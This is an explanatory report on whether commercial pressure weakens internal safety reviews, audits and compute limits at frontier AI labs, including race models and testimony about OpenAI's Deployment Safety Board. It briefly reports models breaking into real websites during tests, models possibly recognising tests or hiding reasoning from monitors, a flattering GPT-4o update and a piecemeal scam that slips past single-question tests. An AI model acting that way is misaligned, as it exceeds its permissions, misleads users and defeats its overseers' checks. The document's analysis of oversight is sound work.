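# Commercial pressure and the weakening of internal audits and compute limits at frontier AI labs

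## Opaque models and the checks labs run on themselves

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google and xAI. These companies sell models whose inner workings they cannot fully explain and rely largely on their own staff to judge whether a model is safe enough to train further, use in-house or sell. Staff test the models, review the results in committees, monitor how people use the product and can, in principle, withhold computing power from a model that worries them. But these employees work for a company that earns money when it releases the model, and critics expect rising sales to weaken the checks.

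Anthropic mostly sells metered access, charging customers for what they use, which the company calls "pay-for-intelligence", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. A customer may ask the model one question or run it for hours as an agent, which uses tools and carries out a task of many steps on its own. In the twelve months to the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue.

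### Why the makers cannot explain their models

A model is opaque when people can measure its outputs but nobody, including its maker, can reliably trace why it produced them. The lab's own engineers can look up every number inside the model and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its 2026 stock-market listing, acknowledged that it may not fully understand how its models work or why they sometimes behave as they do.

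The opacity comes from the way labs build these systems. Engineers take a very large body of text and code, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token. They then adjust the model's internal numbers so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability, and repeat this across the whole body of text. To follow progress they compute one score on text that they kept out of training:

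log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

N is the number of tokens in the held-out text. A lower score means better prediction, but the formula has no term for chemistry, hacking or honesty.

In a post on its own progress, OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on its main test set, which consists of the company's own code. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, and that of a later model that began to produce new results in mathematics was about 0.76. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from roughly 37% to 47%. Over that modest rise, OpenAI's models went from fluent chat to research mathematics, and the company stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss. It expects further "transformative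 capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but it does not know what they will be and admits that it may not be testing for them.

After this first phase, engineers use other methods to draw out what the model has learned, including reinforcement learning (RL), in which they reward the model for outputs that score well. OpenAI notes that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. But these methods also work by rewarding results, so they do not give the engineers an explanation either.

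Testers can only give the model tasks, count how often it does something dangerous and infer what it would do elsewhere. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic research showing how that inference fails. A user can present a romance scam, little by little, as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, so a test made of single questions misses the scam. A model may also score well because the test questions were in its training data, and an AI grader may pass a harmful answer because it comes with a warning.

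Tests can also become too easy to be useful. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed part of the risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. On most of the company's tests of autonomous work, models scored too near the top for the results to distinguish between them. Anthropic therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Staff who work with a model may well know more about it than such tests can reveal, but the survey collected impressions rather than measurements, and the respondents were judging their employer's model. By August Anthropic still held that AI had not doubled the pace of its research, though SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before.

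In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Mowshowitz, a close reader of the labs' safety documents, summarises the evidence in *Anthropic Risk Report*: in tests, the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down and bad at disguising their actions. If so, a monitor that reads the written reasoning should catch most schemes. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but thinly supported, because the evidence comes from tests and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic lists both worries among the limits of its argument.

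### From training run to release

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lets a reader follow a model through its life, though it predates the review stages OpenAI uses now. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at "High" significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at "Critical" opens a new route to such harm, one with no ready precedent.

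OpenAI's first check can come while the model is still in training. If forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage, the company tests a checkpoint, a saved intermediate version of the model. Most models have to meet requirements only before launch. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to sell it. Until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, it must "halt further development".

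The next stage is internal deployment, when the lab's own staff and systems use the model before or without a public release. OpenAI's framework covers significant agents that only staff will use, if they represent a substantial advance in capability. Under the framework, a model rated High for cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. Anthropic reviews a model before deploying it internally, then monitors what it does, partly by scanning records afterwards and partly with software that blocks actions as they happen.

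Anthropic has no plans to release a system it calls Model 2, which it rates somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model in its published line at the time. Staff use Model 2 for software engineering, generating data and managing long-running agents. Assodigitale's *Anthropic completa Model 2 ma ne limita l'uso ai soli processi interni* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not run its full set of tests on the model because it planned no public release, and that the review before internal use found no sign of worse behaviour than in Mythos 5. Running fewer tests makes some sense, because outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach. But a model that helps to build its successors can do damage from inside the company, and Anthropic told investors that flaws passed from one model to the next could be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing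 lists 93 pages of risks*.

OpenAI's framework adds more steps for a model planned for release to customers. The model first goes through automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests it may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can determine whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper work, such as trials with outside experts. If safeguards are necessary, a second report describes them and estimates the remaining risk. The group then recommends for or against release. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

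Around the time of launch, the lab publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. After release, staff look for users who try to get dangerous help from the model. They also run classifiers, smaller programs that detect and block such exchanges, and reassess the model when outsiders find ways to get more capability out of it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the counterpart to OpenAI's framework, and the company describes it as voluntary. Anthropic's oversight at the top also differs from OpenAI's. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects the majority of the board and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the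 trust. The trust may ask for an outside review of the company's risk report, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report. Any such body depends heavily on the information management brings to it, so a mistake that managers have not noticed is unlikely to reach the board.

### Review and audit

Internal review is the lab's own decision process and covers all the steps before launch. A model must pass it before the lab trains it further, lets staff use it or releases it. Reviewers assess whether a particular model may proceed, while auditors check whether the reviews and safeguards work and whether people follow them. An internal audit unit, as banks and other large companies commonly use the term, is independent of the teams it examines and reports to the board.

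An episode at Anthropic shows why the difference between a review and an audit matters. From May 2025 the company released models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations with the models, which numbered 133 million according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reviewer could have correctly concluded that a model with working classifiers was safe enough without knowing that the classifiers were off on one channel. An auditor would have checked the logs. Similarly, Anthropic's models broke into real websites during tests in which they had unintended internet access. According to Mowshowitz, the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records.

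Anthropic disclosed both lapses itself, and Mowshowitz credits it with publishing much that it could have withheld. It has also tried arrangements that come close to audits. For a pilot risk report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) asked METR and a separate internal team, Alignment Stress-Testing, to review the argument, and published their reviews. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* include certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, and the company promises to investigate. Each of these helps, but a review of one report tests an argument about particular models, and a complaints channel works only if somebody has already seen the problem. Advocates of a standing audit unit want staff whose job is to look for problems that nobody has reported.

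### Compute throttling

Compute is the computing power that a lab uses to train or run models. Compute throttling means capping, reducing or cutting off, for safety reasons, the compute given to a model or training run. The term is not standard. Labs talk about pauses, holds and limits. Elsewhere in computing, "throttling" can mean any slowing of a service.

The bluntest compute limit is to hold a training run before it starts or stop it partway, which is what "halt further development" would mean in practice. A lab can also let staff keep using a model but cap the compute of the agents they run, with fewer copies at a time, shorter runs, and a smaller budget for each task. This limits how much an agent can do before a person looks at the result. At the smallest scale, a monitor or an engineer stops a single job that has gone wrong. Software that blocks one forbidden action and lets the job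 continue is a similar control, but it doesn't limit compute.

Labs also ration usage when they are short of chips, which may look the same to a customer as throttling. More chips would end rationing, but throttling should continue until the lab has better safeguards or better evidence. Reserving compute for safety research differs from throttling because it gives chips to a team and need not take any away from a dangerous model. Abandoning a run because the results disappoint is not throttling either. Outsiders can rarely see the reason for a slowdown, so a lab's claim that it has throttled a model is hard to verify without access to its records.

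Throttling compute is more expensive for a lab than holding a committee meeting. Compute and infrastructure were Anthropic's largest expense in the first half of 2026, at $8.9 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that many of the company's infrastructure costs are fixed while its revenue depends on use. A lab that pauses a run may therefore keep paying for the chips.

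### What the labs earn

Reports on the labs' sales mostly quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, whatever it earned earlier. Run rate is not an accounting measure, and companies define it differently. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives this caution about the run rates Anthropic announced in February and May 2026.

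Anthropic's listing has provided firmer numbers. The company filed its accounts on 26 October 2026 and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. US rules require such a filing to include audited full-year accounts, so the revenue figures for 2024 and 2025 are audited, but figures for part of a year need not be. The company reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which brought the total for the first nine months to $33.24 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. The nine-month total is about 86 times its revenue for all of 2024. Third-quarter revenue scales up to roughly $68 billion a year, in line with the run rate of more than $65 billion that The News International's *OpenAI's revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026) gives for the end of July.

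OpenAI is still private, and its figures are less certain. An audited statement for 2025 leaked, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that the Financial Times verified it. The 2026 figures come from unnamed sources. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of September. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites a Reuters source who said in October that OpenAI had told investors the figure was $50 billion and projected $70 billion by the end of the year. The lower figure looks more plausible, because The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports third-quarter revenue equivalent to $40 billion a year.

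| Lab | Period | Amount | Measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2024 | $386 million | Revenue | Company filing, full-year accounts |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.59 billion | Revenue | Company filing, full-year accounts |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $14 billion | Run rate | Company statement |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $47 billion | Run rate | Company statement |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | Run rate | Press report, The News International |
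| Anthropic | Third quarter 2026 | $16.96 billion | Revenue for the quarter | Company statement |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.07 billion | Revenue | Leaked audited statement |
| OpenAI | End of September 2026 | Near $70 billion | Run rate | Unnamed sources, Mills |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | $50 billion | Run rate | Unnamed source, The Paypers |
| OpenAI | Third quarter 2026 | $10 billion | Revenue for the quarter | Unnamed source, The Straits Times |

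The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so the figures show how fast each has grown more reliably than they show which is larger.

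## How sales can weaken internal checks

A lab that charges by use can measure its revenue daily, but it cannot count the accidents its reviews prevented, because accidents that did not happen leave no record. Critics who expect commercial success to weaken internal checks start from this difference. They also argue that managers mistake sales for evidence of safety, grow used to shortcuts and hold power over the reviewers who might object. Part of this argument depends on the models being opaque, but the rest would apply to any product.

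### From revenue to weaker checks

A sales manager who wants an earlier launch can put a dollar figure on each week of delay, while a reviewer who wants more time can only estimate what might go wrong. The harm may also fall on people who never bought the product. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by international experts, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of its examples is AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, where the victims suffer harm that the maker doesn't pay for. Airlines and chemical plants have the same problem, so it doesn't depend on AI models being opaque. But opacity makes it worse, because engineers who can't trace a dangerous fault are less able to say how much harm it is likely to do.

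Sales can be mistaken for evidence of safety only because engineers can't inspect a model and see whether it is sound. Managers rely instead on test scores and on how the model behaves in customers' hands, so millions of satisfied users start to look like one enormous test. Customer use does provide some evidence, since a model that kept breaking customers' software would soon lose those customers. But users notice common faults in work they can judge for themselves. They can't tell that the model would also help a competent poisoner, and they may even like a fault, as OpenAI found with a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

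A lab that shortens a check and has no accident may adopt the shorter check as its new standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, an idea she developed in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after NASA launched it on a cold morning in January 1986. The O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets, had failed. Engineers had known for some time that the seals gave trouble and had added a heat-resistant putty. Because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’*. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how a firm rule against launching below 53°F became a remark that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness".

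A short run of releases without disaster is weak evidence that a lab is being careful. If a careless release has a 5% chance of ending in disaster and a careful one has a 0.1% chance, ten careless releases in a row would still avoid disaster about 60% of the time. Safety standards can slip even when engineers can diagnose problems, as happened at NASA, where engineers could work out what had gone wrong after a flight. But with an opaque model, a near miss may leave nothing to examine.

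*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) shows that conscientious people can drift into danger without anyone deciding to take a risk. It rejects the usual story, in which managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overrode their engineers. Besides schedule pressure, Vaughan examined how knowledge stayed within separate parts of the organisation and how its culture led people to explain away unwelcome test results. The book is therefore poor evidence that sales targets make managers reckless. But sales could speed up the drift Vaughan describes by giving staff a reason to take the first shortcut and by rewarding frequent releases, each of which is another chance to get used to it. CBS News reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that new models may arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

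Finally, reviewers may have to object to people on whom they or their employer depend. Before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, warned about the cold and asked NASA, their employer's customer, to wait, but they did not have enough data to persuade it. Inside a lab, the executives who want a release usually also control the reviewers' pay, staffing and compute. A reviewer who objects to five launches that all go well may lose influence, even if every objection was reasonable. This can happen in any company, but objections to an opaque model are harder to support than those of a bridge inspector who can point to a crack, because the reviewer has to argue from test results to behaviour that nobody has seen yet. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release,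 and the wishes of whoever is in charge can influence such decisions.

### The race model

Even a lab whose managers understood all this might weaken its internal checks for fear of a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes how far rivalry alone would push developers to give up precautions.

In one model of an AI race, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

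A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity", but for companies it can represent how much a firm loses when a rival wins. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own safety level.

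Take two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, where µ is 2 and e is 1. What they do depends on what they know:

- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose complete safety and there is no risk of disaster.
- If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that number. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25% risk of disaster.
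- If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team can afford a safety level of only 0.3, which is the size of its lead. With any more, the weaker team could overtake by dropping its own precautions. The risk of disaster is 70%.

A wide lead has the opposite effect. With capabilities of 1.9 and 0.5, a leader that knows the gap takes every precaution, whereas one that knows only its own capability accepts a 5% risk. Averaged over all the capabilities that chance could assign, however, information makes this race more dangerous. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1:

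| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals also raise the risk. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. If µ ÷ e is 2, the safety level is 1 with two teams and 0.4 with five. A team in a field of five expects to lose four times out of five, and its own carelessness matters only if it wins. Cutting corners therefore does it less expected harm than in a smaller field, while improving its chance of winning by the same amount. However, more rivals lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than corner-cutting. If µ is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams skimp on safety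 and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

Several of the race model's assumptions fit today's labs poorly. Its teams run one race with one winner, while real labs release one AI system after another, and several labs sell theirs at the same time. Each team chooses its safety level directly, but a lab with an opaque AI system does not know how safe that system is. The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators. It also assumes that a disaster hurts every firm equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, whereas a real accident would probably hurt the company responsible more than its competitors.

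Another assumption is that the highest score always wins, and relaxing it reverses the result about information. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let a lead raise the chance of victory without guaranteeing it. A contestant's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead)), where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 95% chance if m is 10. They find that unless the race is highly decisive, rivals are safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger from those who learn that they are close. The AI market seems closer to this less decisive race than to one that a single narrow lead permanently decides, so the older warning about information is a weak argument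 for secrecy between labs.

The original race also consists of a single move, so nobody can respond to what a rival does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other over time. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither races past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster is certain. Finding out faster does not always help, because when trust is moderate it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

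*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can pause and resume while safety research catches up. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low, but if it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. They can then hold back without government coercion, because a disaster would end their own profits. Holding back is harder when firms can hide their internal models, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The size of a disaster may matter less than its likelihood. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a larger catastrophe does not slow the race when all the players share the loss.

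The finding about rivals has held up better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. Spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them. Whether giving each firm more resources makes a disaster more or less likely once AGI arrives depends on which side of that cutoff the market is on.

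### What a four-week delay costs

A simple calculation shows what a lab's management would weigh. Suppose a lab takes in $1 billion a week, somewhat less than the $1.3 billion or so that Anthropic averaged in the third quarter of 2026. A new model would add 5% to sales, or $50 million a week. If reviewers hold it for four weeks, the lab gives up $200 million. Suppose also that the extra review lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The delay is worth its cost if

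reduction in chance × cost of the disaster > $200 million

If the delay reduces the probability of disaster by 0.001, it is worthwhile for society as a whole only when the disaster would cost more than $200 billion. If the lab expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, the delay is worthwhile for the lab only when the disaster would cost more than $2 trillion. Between those two figures, the public would want the lab to wait, but the lab would lose money by doing so. OpenAI defines severe harm as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which falls in that range. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company's prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second kind of prospectus.

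A company also can't lose more than it is worth. Anthropic's planned listing valued it at about $1 trillion, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If the review lowered the chance of a disaster that would wipe out a company of that size by 0.1 percentage points, it would justify giving up at most $1 billion in sales, or 20 weeks of delay. If it lowered the chance by only 0.01 points, it would justify at most two weeks. The answer depends on the size of that reduction, which nobody can measure for an opaque model, while the finance department can work out the $200 million fairly well.

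The $200 million may be too high, because it is revenue rather than profit and some customers will buy four weeks later. But the lab must still pay many of its bills during the hold. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month under its computing deals with SpaceXAI alone once all the capacity is in place. Models also age quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. If a model sells well for six months and its successor arrives on schedule, a four-week hold removes about 15% of its best selling time.

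The calculation above also leaves out competition from rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three forces behind racing: discounting of the future, the hazard that one firm imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. The calculation covers only the harm to others. A lab with rivals can lose much more from a delay, and proposals for labs to slow down together are meant to remove that extra loss.

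Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capabilities index. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took first place and held it for a median of about seven weeks. A four-week delay would take up more than half of that time. GPT-4 had led the index for 352 days before them, so the same delay would have been about 8% of its time in first place.

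These figures probably overstate how quickly a lab loses its position. Epoch counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even if it is within the margin of error. It also tracks models rather than companies, so it counted a change when o1 replaced o1-mini in December 2024, although both were OpenAI models. OpenAI held the lead for 194 days across the two. A four-week delay could easily keep a model from ranking first, but the company would not necessarily lose customers.

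### How commerce can support safety

The same revenue can also make a lab safer. It pays for the people who test and monitor models and for the compute they use. It also lets the lab delay a launch, whereas a company that is running out of money has to launch whatever it has. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as showing $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A hold that cost $200 million would use about 0.15% of that cash. But Yeni Şafak reports that the company has committed at least $417 billion to chips and servers since late 2025, so it already has bills to pay from future sales.

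Business customers have their own reasons to want safe models. A bank cannot let an agent work for hours on its accounts if the agent sometimes deletes them. Five customers bring in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so each is in a good position to complain.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a formal model in which one company supplies a chatbot to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency takes the blame. A safer chatbot is therefore worth more to the agencies, and the supplier can charge more for it even if its own reputation doesn't suffer.

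In this market, competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, since an agency with fewer accidents can take business from the others. The supplier may still spend too little, because it cannot collect the full value of its work. If safety training costs $10 million and saves the agencies $15 million, but the supplier can recover only half the saving in fees, it will not do the training. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum standard raises spending on safety, though a strict one cuts profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

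The argument is strongest for everyday reliability, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The travel agency is harmed by bad advice, notices it and can change supplier. If a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital, neither the agency nor its customers lose anything directly, and the hospital has no contract with the supplier that it could cancel.

Lawsuits and bad publicity could make the lab pay for harm to such outsiders. Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results, NDTV Profit reports, and that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News. In the delay calculation, if the lab expected to bear half the harm instead of a tenth, the four-week hold would be worth its cost to the lab for any disaster above $400 billion, down from $2 trillion. Companies going public commonly list every risk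 they can think of, so Anthropic's warnings are weak evidence of how managers behave. But Anthropic also acknowledged in the filing that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors, Yeni Şafak reports.

### What each argument predicts

If sales weaken internal checks, we would expect labs to test for less time as revenue grows or a rival's launch approaches. We would also expect shortcuts that staff once took under pressure to become written policy later. The damage would probably be worst where customers would not notice it, in tests for rare catastrophes and in long-term safety research that competes with products for compute. Reviewers who kept objecting would probably lose influence, staff or their jobs.

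If sales strengthen internal checks, we would expect the richest labs to test their models longest and find it easiest to hold one back. Labs that depend on business customers should be stricter than those that rely on consumer subscriptions or investors' money. They should also tighten their safeguards after an incident that frightens customers, and keep them tight after the publicity fades.

A growing safety budget does not show whether sales weaken internal checks, because spending can double while the time spent on each model falls if the lab releases models three times as often. Better reliability does not show this either, since even a lab that neglects catastrophic risks has good reason to stop its agents from deleting customers' files. If a lab gave up large sales to prevent a harm its customers would never notice, before an accident or a regulator forced it to, that would be strong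 evidence against the claim that sales weaken checks. The claim would gain support if a prosperous lab dropped a check that protected only outsiders.

When a lab shortens its tests or changes a threshold, the timing alone cannot show that commercial pressure was the cause. The lab may have automated the tests or learned that the old threshold was set at the wrong level. To determine the reason, outsiders need evidence of what the people involved knew and why they acted, preferably from records made at the time or testimony under oath.

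## OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board and the GPT-4 releases

In the spring of 2026, former OpenAI executives and directors testified about how the company had run its safety reviews before November 2023. They were witnesses in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI as a charity and now runs a rival lab, xAI. Musk accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of turning the charity into a business to enrich themselves. Some of the testimony concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a committee responsible for examining new models before release. Altman's critics describe three occasions on which someone bypassed this committee, tried to bypass it, or misreported what it had approved.

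### A committee shared with Microsoft

The Deployment Safety Board was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and supplied the computing power for its models. In return, it gained the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, including the Bing search engine, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a statement for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. The two companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021, well before any law or outside commitment required them.

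OpenAI and Microsoft first agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", such as being built into Bing. Staff from both companies prepared a file on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. It covered adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and outside evaluations where the companies thought them appropriate. The review also included an attempt to find out what the model could do. Microsoft then ran its own review of the finished product, because some safeguards, such as content filters, can only be tested at that stage. By October 2023, several models, including GPT-4, had been through the joint process.

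Microsoft's description does not explain what happened when the two companies disagreed. It also names no members, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee included anyone who wasn't responsible for sales. Nothing in it suggests that anyone audited whether staff brought the committee every model they should have.

OpenAI's board of directors, which was separate from the Deployment Safety Board, governed the charity and could hire or dismiss the chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as Musk's paid expert, explained that a charity's directors oversee its managers rather than run it themselves. OpenAI's directors therefore depended on Altman and his staff to learn whether the Deployment Safety Board had done its work. According to Piedmont Exedra, Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, said in her video deposition that she had thought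 the company's structure could resist pressure from investors, but only if OpenAI's leaders kept the directors informed.

### The India test

Microsoft, which had helped write the rules, is accused of being the first to break them. It tested an early version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the model's public release in March 2023. The *New Yorker* investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026, reports that Microsoft did so without completing a required safety review. *OpenAI #16* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage and identifies the system as an early GPT-4, while the magazine calls it an early version of ChatGPT.

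McCauley learned of the test by chance, when an employee took her aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored".

This evidence is journalism rather than sworn testimony, although Hilton spoke under his own name. The quoted passage includes no reply from Altman or Microsoft. In a 2023 statement, Microsoft said it had tested GPT-4 with OpenAI, then tested Bing Chat, the chatbot it built on the model, over numerous rounds before a limited preview. It said it had also added content filters and a cap on the length of conversations. The statement does not mention India. It may still be accurate about the preview, but careful testing before the preview would not make up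 for an earlier public trial in India without the required review.

The passage doesn't describe anyone being harmed. Mowshowitz does claim that the test had one lasting effect, putting "Sydney" into the training data of later models. Sydney was the code name of the Bing chatbot, which became notorious for being hostile and erratic. Labs train models on text from the web, so anything people publish about a chatbot can shape later ones. However, Bing's wider release in February 2023 produced far more writing about Sydney than a trial in one country could have, so later models would probably have picked up the name without the test.

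The breach may have mattered even though no harm followed. The committee was there to find out whether a model was dangerous, so a company that skips the review because a model seems safe has assumed the answer. An early GPT-4 was weak by later standards, but staff who see a colleague or a partner miss a review without consequence have less reason to delay a stronger model for one. NASA's engineers gradually came to accept problems with the shuttle's seals in much the same way.

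### GPT-4 features presented as approved

The second dispute is about features planned for GPT-4. Critics allege that OpenAI's directors were told these features had been approved when not all of them had been through the review. If so, this weakened the directors' oversight more than telling them nothing would have, because directors who believe a review has taken place have no reason to ask for one.

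At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a broader charge, telling Altman that former colleagues, including former directors McCauley and Helen Toner, had accused him of lying about OpenAI's safety processes, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. That was Molo's summary, and the judge had told the jury that lawyers' questions are not facts. McCauley was more guarded in her deposition, saying, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

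Altman denied intending to mislead the directors. He said he regretted "misunderstandings" and acknowledged "a breakdown of trust". Comparing the Deployment Safety Board's dated approvals for each feature with the minutes of the directors' meetings would show whether the directors had been misinformed, but not whether Altman knew it.

### GPT-4 Turbo

The best evidence is Mira Murati's testimony about a later model. Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, and the court played her video deposition on 6 May 2026. She testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*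 notes that the *New Yorker* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4.

Murati had checked Altman's claim with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department. She testified that Kwon's account did not match Altman's, so she had the committee review the model as a precaution.

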